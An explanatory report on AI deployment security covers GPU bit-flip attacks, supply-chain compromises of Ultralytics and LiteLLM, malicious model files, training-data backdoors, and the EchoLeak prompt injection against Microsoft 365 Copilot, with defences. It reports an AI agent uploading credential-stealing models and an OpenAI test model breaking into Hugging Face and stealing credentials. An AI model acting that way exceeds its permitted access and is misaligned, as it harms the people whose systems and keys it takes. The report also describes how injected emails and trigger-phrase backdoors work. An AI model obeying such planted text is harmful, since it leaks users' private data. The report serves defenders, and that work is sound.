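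The attacker must be able to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, for instance because a cloud provider lets several customers take turns on it. Someone who can only send questions to a model does not have this access.

Nvidia's recommended defence is error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores check bits alongside the data. These GPUs probably store one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. With this layout, ECC can repair one flipped bit in each group and detect two. If three or more flip, it may change the data to a wrong value without reporting an error. The check bits take up 6.25 per cent as much space as the data, or about 3 gigabytes on a 48-gigabyte card. Reading and writing the check bits also takes time, so an operator should measure the slowdown with its own model.

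ECC stopped GPUHammer, but it does not fully stop Lin and colleagues' stronger attack. With ECC off, they flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on the A6000 and 378,000 on the related A5000. Across four types of GPU, they found roughly 190,000 flipped bits, and ECC could have repaired more than 99 per cent of them. The rest included 387 double flips, which ECC can only detect, and two triple flips, which it can miss.

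With ECC on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000. Each error makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud and so reduce the GPU's availability to as little as about 75 per cent. Lin and colleagues also used the attack to take control of the system with ECC on. They informed Nvidia and the major cloud providers in April 2026, and Nvidia planned a security notice for 25 August.

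ECC is still useful because it repairs most accidental bit flips, and a crash is usually better than a silently altered model. But on these GPUs, an operator with a valuable model should not share the hardware with strangers. The GPU also counts the errors it corrects, so an alarm for a sudden rise takes almost no effort to set up.

### Checks for operators who run their own servers

Signing a model file protects the weights only until the server has loaded them. To detect later corruption, an operator can calculate a checksum (a short number that changes if the data change) when it approves the file, then check the weights in memory against it at regular intervals. An hourly check adds little work, because a typical language model already reads most or all of its weights for every token it generates.

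However, checksums would not have revealed any of Anthropic's three faults, because the weights were intact. To detect such faults, an operator needs to run a fixed set of test questions continuously on every live server.

| Fault | Checksum of weights | ECC | Fixed test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request goes to the wrong kind of server | No | No | If they take the same route as real requests |
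| Software drops likely tokens | No | No | If they run under normal load |
| Bit flips in a stored weight | Yes | Usually | If the flip changes the answers |
| Processor miscalculates | No | No | If they trigger the defect |

A fault in one server is much easier to see in that server's own results than in an average across all servers. If one server in 50 drops from 90 to 50 per cent correct, the average falls by only 0.8 points. The alarm limit has to allow for the number of tests, since testing 50 servers every hour produces 1,200 results a day. An alarm set at two standard errors below normal would go off by chance about 27 times a day, and one set at four about once a month. With 200 questions per test, four standard errors are about 8.5 points, so the alarm would catch a badly broken server but miss a slight decline. To detect a slight decline, the operator can combine a week of results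 for each type of hardware and compare the types, much as the Codex team compared its machines.

Comparing probabilities is more sensitive than marking answers right or wrong. The operator stores a reference answer to each question and the probability the model gave each token in that answer, then checks whether a server still calculates nearly the same probabilities. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers differently, so the operator must first measure how much these probabilities vary between healthy servers.

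Once a test has found a difference, an engineer still has to locate the cause. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this by comparing the intermediate results of a faulty server program with those of a trusted one to find the component where they diverge. It identified the cause on the first attempt in 80 per cent of tests on 17 real bugs, at about $30 a case. It needs a trusted version, which an operator may not have for a new model.

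### Checks for operators who rent a model

Most organisations reach a language model only through a provider's API and can't inspect the weights or the hardware. They can often request a specific release instead of the newest one, which is called pinning the version. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, notes that Anthropic has said it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. But Opus 4.1 gave worse answers to some requests for 56.5 hours in August 2025 because of a failed upgrade to the serving software. Pinning keeps an operator from being moved to a new model, but it doesn't prevent faults in how the provider runs the old one. It also doesn't stop changes to the default settings and hidden instructions of a finished product such as Claude Code.

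A customer can also run its own test questions. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 200 questions of 1,000 tokens each cost $2, or $48 a day if they run every hour. The questions should come from the customer's real work and use the same platform, region and settings. They should start new conversations, because sticky routing could otherwise keep the test on one healthy server. Also sending them through a second platform helps locate a fault. In August 2025, a customer with access to Sonnet 4 through both Anthropic and Bedrock could have seen the difference and moved important work to Bedrock.

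Ordinary logs can also reveal a fault. *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) describes an audit of 390,195 records from OpenAI's model by a developer known as vguptaa45, who reported in June that its reasoning tended to stop at exactly 516 tokens. The affected answers came quickly and were often wrong. A cluster at one exact length suggests a cut-off somewhere in the service but doesn't prove one. A customer who records each answer's length, delay and model version can look for such patterns without reading any text.

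Providers' status pages are worth subscribing to, but early notices contain little information. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) at first listed three affected services and gave no cause. A large customer can ask for a contract that guarantees advance notice of changes to weights, default settings and hidden instructions; a minimum period during which old versions remain available; and prompt notice of quality faults, with dates, platforms and the share of requests affected. The most useful term requires the provider to list the customer's own affected requests. Without such a list, a company that used Sonnet 4 to summarise contracts in August 2025 would have had to recheck a month of summaries to find the few that came from the wrong servers.

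## Tampered packages, model files and training data

A checksum can show that a model file is still the one the operator approved. It gives no protection if someone tampered with the model, its training data or the software that runs it before that approval. Python developers usually install packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection that anyone can upload to. In December 2024 an attacker put malicious code into four releases of one such package, Ultralytics, which recognises objects in images and which people had downloaded 61 million times.

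### How the attacker got into Ultralytics

Ultralytics built its releases with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs when someone changes a project's code or proposes a change. Each proposed change comes from a branch, a named copy of the code, and one of the project's jobs inserted the branch's name into a command. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) describes how an outsider proposed two changes on 4 December from branches whose names contained a second command. When GitHub's machine ran the job, this second command downloaded and started the attacker's script.

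The attacker then planted code in the build cache, where jobs keep files for reuse, and the next release job copied that code into the package. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), an entry in a public database of security flaws, records that the malicious code was in the files on PyPI but not in the project's public repository, so a customer who read the source code on GitHub before installing would not have found it.

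Ultralytics published two clean releases, and then the attacker came back with an old upload token, a kind of password for publishing on PyPI. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, gives PyPI's logged times for the first two malicious releases, and the security company Snyk gives times for the last two:

| Release | Way in | Available (UTC) | Effect |
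|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | Build cache | 4 Dec 20:51 – 5 Dec 09:15 | Ran a cryptocurrency miner |
| 8.3.42 | Build cache | 5 Dec 12:47 – 13:47 | Ran a cryptocurrency miner |
| 8.3.45 | Upload token | 7 Dec 01:41 – 10:08 | Sent environment variables and a file list to the attacker |
| 8.3.46 | Upload token | 7 Dec 02:27 – 10:09 | Ran a miner on Linux |

The newest release on PyPI was malicious for a total of about 22 hours. Version 8.3.45 was potentially the most harmful of the four malicious releases because it collected environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys. The attacker collected them through a free web service that kept only the first 100 messages, and Linux machines reached that limit in 43 seconds. Each run sent two messages, so the service recorded 50 runs, 44 of which were automated jobs on GitHub Actions.

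Users noticed the miner because their processors ran at full load. Google's Colab, which rents out computing time, banned some users for suspected abuse, and someone found that the package on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub. William Woodruff of the security firm Trail of Bits called Ultralytics "very lucky" that the attacker had only installed a miner. He overlooked the environment variables, but a release that only copied keys might well have gone undetected for longer.

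### What PyPI's safeguards revealed

Ultralytics used Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI gives a project's build job short-lived permission to upload, so the project needs no stored token. PyPI also stored attestations, which are signed records of the job and source code version that produced each file. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the first two malicious releases had valid attestations, so investigators could rule out a stolen token and look for the fault in the source code or the build. The last two had no attestations, suggesting that the attacker had used a token that Ultralytics had never revoked.

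The attestations correctly recorded that Ultralytics' own job had built the files. This supports Woodruff, who disagreed with the claim by Glenn Jocher, the head of Ultralytics, in the project's advisory that the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". The attacker had used a ready-made script against a well-known type of weakness, and the same component had already had a flaw of this type earlier in the year.

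An installer that rejected files without attestations would have blocked the last two releases but accepted the first two. Few operators could have applied this rule to every package, because only about 9 per cent of the 360 most popular packages then had attestations for their latest release.

### LiteLLM, compromised twice in 2026

The LiteLLM compromise in March was probably the most serious of any machine-learning package in 2026. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from a company's programs to many language-model providers, so the machines that run it usually hold access keys for several paid services. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's build job always installed the newest version of Trivy, a security scanner, without checking a hash. When attackers published a tampered version of Trivy, the job ran it, and the attackers obtained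 LiteLLM's upload token. They then released two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM releases in 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM says the releases were available for only about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer period is more plausible, because people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would have produced about 68,000 downloads, even if every one had been of a malicious version. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that the releases may also have exposed credentials from hundreds of thousands of build pipelines.

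PyPI took down the March releases much faster than the first Ultralytics release, but attackers can use stolen keys until someone changes them. LiteLLM's second compromise began with such a key. In May the company accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool. It removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October an attacker used the key to gain control of all of LiteLLM's code repositories (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). LiteLLM said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0 on 21 October.

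The compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 was on PyPI for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, found that the malware used Python's startup hooks, so it ran whenever Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals can run models on such accounts at the owners' expense. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

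In May attackers also published malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including the Python package of the model developer Mistral AI. LiteLLM was not affected because it calls Mistral's service directly instead of installing the package. In November attackers hijacked the Python package for Microsoft's Agent Framework and released two malicious versions within about half an hour, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*.

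None of these attacks depended on machine learning, and the same methods work against a package for web servers. But machine learning made the targets attractive, because computer-vision users have powerful machines and gateway users have keys to expensive models.

### Model files that run code

Schulz and colleagues found no malicious model file in the Ultralytics case, but a model file can carry malware too. Python's pickle format saves an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. To restore a table of weights, for example, the instructions call a function that creates tables. The format does not restrict which functions a file may call, so an attacker can write a file that calls `os.system` to run any command while Python loads the file.

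Safer formats such as safetensors leave out the instructions. A safetensors file starts with a list of its tables, with each one's name, number format, size and position, and the rest is plain numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and does not need to call any function named in the file. PyTorch, the most widely used library for neural networks, still loads pickle files, but since early 2025 it has by default allowed them to call only a short list of functions.

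Scanners search pickle files for suspicious function calls. Two scanners flagged genuine Ultralytics models because the files used `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name. The models needed it for an ordinary purpose, but an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function indirectly. A scanner that permits `getattr` to avoid such false alarms will therefore miss some attacks.

Malicious code can also sit outside the weights file. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, lets a model's configuration file refer to Python files stored beside the weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes models that an AI agent uploaded on 24 November. Anyone who loaded one with `trust_remote_code` switched on ran a credential-stealing program before the loader read any weights. One of the models had no weights,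 and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The site disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories the same day, and researchers found no real victims. Converting the weights to safetensors would not have helped, because the weights were harmless or missing.

Datasets can also run malicious code. In July 2026 an intruder uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face that ran code on one of the site's processing machines. The dataset exploited a loader that ran code supplied with the data, and a configuration field whose text the system treated as code, much as Ultralytics' job had treated a branch name. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder then stole credentials and entered several internal clusters, but it reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The intruder turned out to be a model that OpenAI was testing (CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face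 calls last month's hack by OpenAI*). In June, Underhill's *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (2026) had reported another flaw that let malicious models run code.

### Backdoors and bulk degradation

A model file that contains only numbers can still be harmful if an attacker influenced its training. The attacker may have poisoned the training to make the model perform worse in general, or to plant a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally except when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

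The larger a spam filter's training archive, the more messages an attacker must add to weaken the filter. Suppose a naive Bayes filter is trained on 8,000 legitimate messages and 2,000 spam messages, and "invoice" appears in 5 per cent of the legitimate messages and 20 per cent of the spam. The word's weight as evidence of spam is ln 4, or about 1.4. To reduce that weight to zero, an attacker has to add 1,500 messages that contain the word and are labelled legitimate, which raises its frequency in legitimate mail to 20 per cent. With an archive 100 times as large, the attacker would need 150,000. The attacker would also have to repeat this for many other words, and the operator would see the filter's recall fall in routine tests.

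For a backdoor, the attacker invents a phrase that nobody uses, such as "falcon ledger", and sends 250 harmless newsletters that contain it. They enter the archive as legitimate mail. Filters commonly add one to each word count and two to each message total, so that a phrase never seen in spam does not get an infinite weight. The new phrase's weight is then

ln [ (1 / 2,002) / (251 / 8,252) ] ≈ −4.1

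A spam message that scores +4 now gets through if it includes the phrase. In an archive 100 times as large, the phrase's weight is still −4.1, even though the newsletters' share of the archive has dropped from 2.4 to 0.025 per cent. The clean messages do not contain the phrase, so adding more of them does not weaken the backdoor. Routine tests will not find the backdoor because no test message contains the phrase.

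### 250 poisoned documents

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found a similar pattern in language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing some ordinary text, then a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

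Poisoning worked reliably with 250 documents at every model size, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Their share was about 20 times higher for the smallest model, which was trained on less text, yet the effect was much the same. Smaller experiments with fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, also suggested that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

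The experiment only taught models to produce gibberish, which is easy to notice and of little use to a criminal except to disrupt a service. It is uncertain whether so few documents could teach a model to write insecure code or leak data on a signal, or whether the result holds for the largest commercial models, which also go through a good deal of later training that might weaken a backdoor. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's filters.

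### Which operators poisoning concerns

Raff and colleagues consider poisoning unrealistic for the average company. They cite evaluations in which it often failed even under conditions that favoured the attacker, and argue that an attacker who must alter a lot of data would do better to use another method. They also found no real cases in which an attacker without full knowledge of the system had poisoned a model, but they excluded attacks carried out by hand from their search. In one such attack, Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to write racist messages. In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view, drawing on earlier research to call poisoning "particularly effective and insidious".

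The argument that an attacker must alter a lot of data holds for degrading a model's overall performance but is weak for backdoors, since 250 documents were enough to plant one. The rest of the disagreement is largely due to the two sides considering different operators. A company that forecasts stock levels from its own sales records, labelled by its own staff, fits Raff and colleagues' assumptions because an outsider would first have to break in.

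The operator of a spam filter or malware detector is in a weaker position, because strangers supply part of the training data. Sending 250 newsletters costs almost nothing. The operator can limit how many training messages come from any one sender. With a limit of five per domain, the attacker in the example would need 50 domains. With a linear filter, but not a neural network, an analyst can also list words that have large weights but come from only a few senders.

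An operator who rents a language model depends on the provider to filter the training data, and can mainly limit the damage a bad answer can cause. The number of poisoned documents hardly matters to an operator who downloads a finished model from a stranger, because whoever trained the model controlled all of its data.

### What each control would have caught

| Control | Ultralytics 8.3.41–42 | Ultralytics 8.3.45–46 | LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Backdoor in training data |
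|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version and hash | Yes, unless approved that day | Yes, unless approved that day | Yes, unless approved that day | No |
| Three-day wait for new releases | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Required signature | No | Yes | No | No |
| Inventory | Only afterwards | Only afterwards | Only afterwards | Only afterwards |
| Signed data and labels | No | No | No | If someone changes them after labelling |
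| Isolated loading | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Little help | No |

An operator can pin a package to one version, as with a rented model, but PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations in March installed the newest version available. A lock file records a hash of each package as well as its version, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. The common command `pip freeze` records only version numbers, so its output is not a lock file. The lock must also cover build tools, since the LiteLLM compromise began with an unpinned scanner. A matching hash doesn't show that the approved version was safe. An operator who made a lock file on the evening of 4 December 2024 would have locked in the miner, and an internal copy of the package could have kept supplying it after PyPI removed the original.

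A waiting period reduces that risk. Installers such as uv can ignore any release less than three days old, and PyPI removed every malicious release of Ultralytics and LiteLLM within 13 hours, before such a wait would have ended. The method relies on someone else finding the malware during the wait, so it would not stop a release that behaved normally for its first week. It also delays security fixes, so some update tools skip the wait for them.

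A valid signature proves where a file came from, and LiteLLM's October release did come from LiteLLM. The company has since replaced its stored signing key with short-lived credentials tied to the build job. Attackers can no longer steal a stored key, but an attacker who controls the build job would still get a valid signature. Similarly, if a developer trains a model on poisoned data and signs the file, the signature will be genuine and the model will still contain the backdoor.

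An inventory, or bill of materials, lists every package, model and dataset with its version, hash, source and the systems that use it. For a model, it should also name the base model and the training data, so that the operator can find every model trained on a dataset that later proves to be poisoned. An inventory doesn't show whether a listed item is malicious, and it omits whatever nobody recorded. Most of the Linux runs in the Ultralytics record were on temporary build machines, which a list of permanent servers would leave out. After the October attack, LiteLLM advised customers to change every password and key that an affected computer could reach, so a useful inventory also records which passwords and keys each computer can reach.

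Raff and colleagues propose signing each training example together with its label. If anyone later changes either, the signature no longer matches. An attacker then has to tamper with the data before it is labelled or get work as a labeller. Having several people label each example helps against a dishonest labeller. If two of 20 labellers are dishonest and each example goes to one person, they control 10 per cent of the labels. If each example goes to three people chosen at random and the majority decides, the two control 1.6 per cent. But neither measure would detect the 250 newsletters, because all their labels are correct.

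In isolated loading, the operator opens an unfamiliar model on a machine with no internet connection and no keys, converts the weights to safetensors, and moves only the converted file to the live system. This leaves behind any code in the original file, but it does not remove a backdoor in the weights. The isolation has to be strong, since the intruder at Hugging Face got from one processing machine into several clusters. An image-recognition package can usually work without an internet connection, but a gateway like LiteLLM needs both a connection and keys. An operator can still give the gateway separate keys with low spending limits, so that a thief gains less and the theft shows up sooner on the bill.

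## The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send a company's internal data to an outsider. Copilot is an office assistant that uses a language model to answer questions from an employee's emails, files and chats. The attacker did not need to tamper with the model or its training data, because the model would follow instructions in an ordinary email. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Aim Security called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

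### From an incoming email to an outgoing request

EchoLeak was a case of prompt injection. When an employee asks Copilot a question, search software finds relevant passages in the mail and files the employee has permission to read, and passes them to the model with the question. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the example of an email that refers to a guide on taking leave. The email has no effect until the employee asks Copilot about leave, perhaps weeks later. The search then retrieves the email, and the model follows the instructions in it and puts private data into a web request. The employee's software sends this request automatically when displaying the answer.

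According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, the attack could expose anything in the model's context window, including the whole chat history and any file or message that Copilot had retrieved. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, match the steps of the attack with controls from a standard government catalogue:

| Step | Ordinary control |
|---|---|
| An email with instructions reaches the mailbox | Spam protection and input checks |
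| Copilot retrieves it alongside internal data | Least privilege |
| The answer combines private data with an outside address | Rules on where information may flow |
| Software requests that address automatically | Protection of the network boundary |

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task requires. The researchers got past Microsoft's existing classifier for injected instructions, its filter that removed links from answers, and its list of approved addresses.

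Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, attributes the flaw to a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Operators can use these as a checklist, because removing any one prevents this kind of theft.

### Severity and known exploitation

GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists two severity scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both describe an easy attack over the internet that requires no account or user action. Microsoft's score is higher because it also counts damage beyond the flawed component, which adds 1.1 points under the CVSS formula, and slight damage to integrity, which adds 0.7.

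Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, so customers had nothing to install. It disclosed the flaw on 11 June. On 16 November 2026, GCVE still showed an estimated 7 per cent chance of exploitation, higher than for 94 per cent of catalogued flaws. An operator who ranks repairs by such estimates should first remove from the list any flaws that the provider has already fixed.

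Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak and that no customers were affected. Customers have to rely on that statement because the attack ran largely inside Microsoft's service and would probably have left them little evidence to examine.

Similar flaws have appeared since. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) records another in Copilot, which scored 9.3. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes a third, which scored 6.5 because it required some user action and did less damage beyond the flawed component. Microsoft reported no exploitation of either. Other companies' products have the same weakness. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which an email made ChatGPT's research tool search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an outside address. The attack worked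 every time in the researchers' tests.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Databases have a similar weakness if programmers build queries carelessly. Suppose a web shop looks up orders by inserting a customer's name into a line of SQL, the language of database queries. A customer who types a piece of SQL instead of a name can change what the query does, which is called SQL injection. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries. The program first sends the query with a gap in it:

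`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?`

The database works out the structure of the query before it fills in the name, so it can treat whatever the customer types only as a name. If the customer types SQL, the database searches for orders under that text and finds none.

A language model has no such gap, because the operator's instructions, the employee's question and the stranger's email reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it calculates each new token from the whole sequence. Developers can mark where the email begins and ends, but the marks are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples how to treat them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, concludes that there may never be a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection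 in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which neither prompting nor further training reliably made models keep instructions and data apart.

The comparison also fails because users sometimes want the model to follow instructions in a document. An employee who writes "do what Maria asks in her last email" wants the model to treat that email as an instruction, whereas a web shop has no reason to run a customer's name as a query.

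David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because developers who believe it will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted helper that an outsider can talk into misusing its authority. Narisetty and colleagues find the comparison helpful because SQL injection ended when programmers stopped trying to recognise malicious queries and changed how they built queries. The disagreement makes little practical difference because both recommend fixed limits outside the model.

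### Resisting or filtering the text

Many defences try to stop the model from following injected text. Developers can mark outside text, repeat the user's request after it, train the model on examples of attacks, or put a separate filter in front of the model. These filters are classifiers, so attackers can evade them with adversarial inputs, as they can with spam filters.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences of these and related kinds, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had tested with fixed collections of attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most. They also held a contest with more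 than 500 participants, who together defeated the defences in every scenario. The researchers' automated attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time on a selection of those scenarios.

The attack software used by Nasr and colleagues could read each filter's verdict and confidence score, an advantage that someone emailing a company would not have. It succeeded in 71 per cent of attacks against a filter called PIGuard. In *AutoDojo*, by Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), the attacker learned only whether each injection worked, and used a language model to write a better one. PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack on one model, but 28 per cent of the adapted attacks succeeded. The two studies are not directly comparable, but the lower figure is probably closer to what an outsider could achieve. It is still far too high for an assistant with access to confidential files.

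Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed against a model trained to resist. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, against an attacker that adapts. The attacker succeeded in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, a hundred attempts would have succeeded in 99 per cent of cases, so some cases must be much harder than others. Newer models may do better, but an operator can learn little from a single-attempt success rate when an attacker can send a hundred emails for almost nothing.

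Filters are still worth having if they take few resources to run, because they stop unsophisticated attacks. But their false alarms keep the assistant from using legitimate emails. Nasr and colleagues found that filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences, and that making them strict enough to catch the adapted attacks would cause many more.

### Limiting what the text can trigger

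Other defences limit what can happen if the model obeys the attacker. A separate program checks each action the model requests, such as opening a file or sending a message, against fixed rules. One system, Progent, has rules for each tool the model can use. A rule might allow payments only to suppliers on an approved list. Another system, CaMeL, labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it, and checks the labels before every action. If an email causes the model to request that a confidential file be sent to a stranger, the program blocks the request.

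Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. CaMeL let through no attacks of the kind it was designed to stop, and the model completed 77 per cent of its tasks, compared with 84 per cent without the defence. CaMeL also uses nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive. Progent's developers reported that the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent.

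However, these figures come from fixed attacks, which had previously made text-based defences look strong too. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive attack on Progent, using a small open model. The results of the three studies are:

| Defence | Tested by | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adapted attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking text, or repeating the request | Nasr and colleagues | As few as 1% | Over 95% |
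| Training on attacks (MetaSecAlign) | Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |
| Filter (PIGuard) | Ma and colleagues | 0% | 28% |
| Rules for each action (Progent) | Narisetty and colleagues | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Without Progent, 25.8 per cent of the fixed attacks succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues wrote their adaptive attack by hand and tried only one type, so the result is weak evidence on its own. But Ma and colleagues also found that Progent withstood their automated attacks on one model, while four other defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks failed. They tested ten defences in all and concluded that most either made the assistant considerably less useful or left it insecure.

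Rules can fail when the information they use is wrong or missing. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into a question, the system treats it as the employee's own. FIDES, another label-based system, fails open because it trusts any data that someone forgot to label. Narisetty and colleagues also find that most of these systems prevent harmful actions better than they prevent leaks.

Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when a vague request, such as "deal with this email", left the choice of action to the document than when the user named the action. If the user has not said what should happen, a rule has little to check the model's actions against. Operators can reduce this risk by offering specific commands, such as "summarise" or "add to calendar", each with only the permissions it needs.

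### Least privilege for an office assistant

David C repeats a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger cannot search a company's files, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email should not be able to either. Under this rule, the assistant could still summarise a customer's complaint but could not check it against the contract, and such comparisons are a large part of an assistant's value.

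The operator can instead let the assistant read both documents but remove its ability to send data out. It would answer in plain text, without images or outside links, and could not send messages by itself. Employees would lose conveniences such as clickable links but could still ask about the contract. This would have stopped EchoLeak's last step, even after the model had followed the email's instructions.

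Asking users to confirm an action helps only if the action triggers a prompt. EchoLeak's request was sent automatically, so the employee had nothing to approve. Frequent prompts also lose their effect. If an assistant asks for confirmation 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, an employee will see a malicious request about once every 250 working days and will probably approve it out of habit. Operators should reserve confirmation for rare and serious actions, and show the recipient and the exact data being sent.

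Copilot also has a setting that stops it from using outside email, which would have blocked EchoLeak's way in during the four months before the fix. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that such separation makes the assistant less useful. A sales team that depends on customers' emails would lose much more of the benefit than a team that mostly exchanges internal reports.

A company's own network controls may not cover data sent out by an AI assistant. In the ShadowLeak case, the request left from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's firewall and monitoring software could have missed it. A customer who rents such an assistant needs the provider to restrict outgoing requests and supply a log of them. David C recommends recording the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, and investigating failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to succeed.

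An operator can measure the model's resistance and the limits around it with two harmless tests. In the first, a tester emails a test mailbox from an outside account about an invented project and includes an instruction, such as to end the answer with a particular word. The tester then asks the assistant about the project many times and counts how often it follows the instruction. In the second, the email tells the assistant to contact a web address that the tester owns, and the tester checks whether any request arrives. It is normal for the model to follow the instruction occasionally, but even one outgoing request in 1,000 attempts is a fault in the limits that needs repair.

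These measures do not ensure that the assistant's answers are true. An email can still lead it to report the wrong bank account for a supplier, and the attack succeeds if an employee pays into that account.

### Vassilev's impossibility argument

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt (Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*). *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article in May 2026. It adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement. The argument has five steps:

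1. Guardrails are finite, and applying them is a computation. Vassilev models them as a program that checks proofs of statements about prompts.
2. Prompts can have any length, and infinitely many are prohibited, because adding a harmless sentence to a prohibited prompt gives a longer prohibited prompt.
3. For any number n, only finitely many programs are at most n bits long, and each outputs at most one prompt. Infinitely many prohibited prompts are therefore impossible to output with a program that short.
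4. Suppose the checker could prove this about some prompt. Another program could then search through all prohibited prompts and all proofs, and output the first prompt that has such a proof. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, so for large n the search program is itself shorter than n bits.
5. The search program would then output a prompt that no program of its length can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never prove the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

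If n is one million, for example, it takes 20 bits to write down. If the rest of the search program takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has 10,020 bits, far fewer than a million.

Vassilev infers from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. But the unprovable statements are about the length of the programs that output a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without computing the shortest program that would print it. Vassilev also defines the prohibited prompts as those that the policy blocks, so the proof concerns prompts that the guardrails already stop. Moreover, a guardrail that rejects every prompt is finite and lets no attack through. It would be useless, but the theorem does not require guardrails to be useful, so it cannot exclude this case.

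A second theorem covers real models, whose context windows are finite. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, and in principle a finite list could classify them all. In practice, the list would be too long to write. A window of a million tokens holds about four million characters, and with 100 different characters there are about 10 to the power of 8,000,000 prompts of that length. This practical limit is unrelated to Gödel's theorem.

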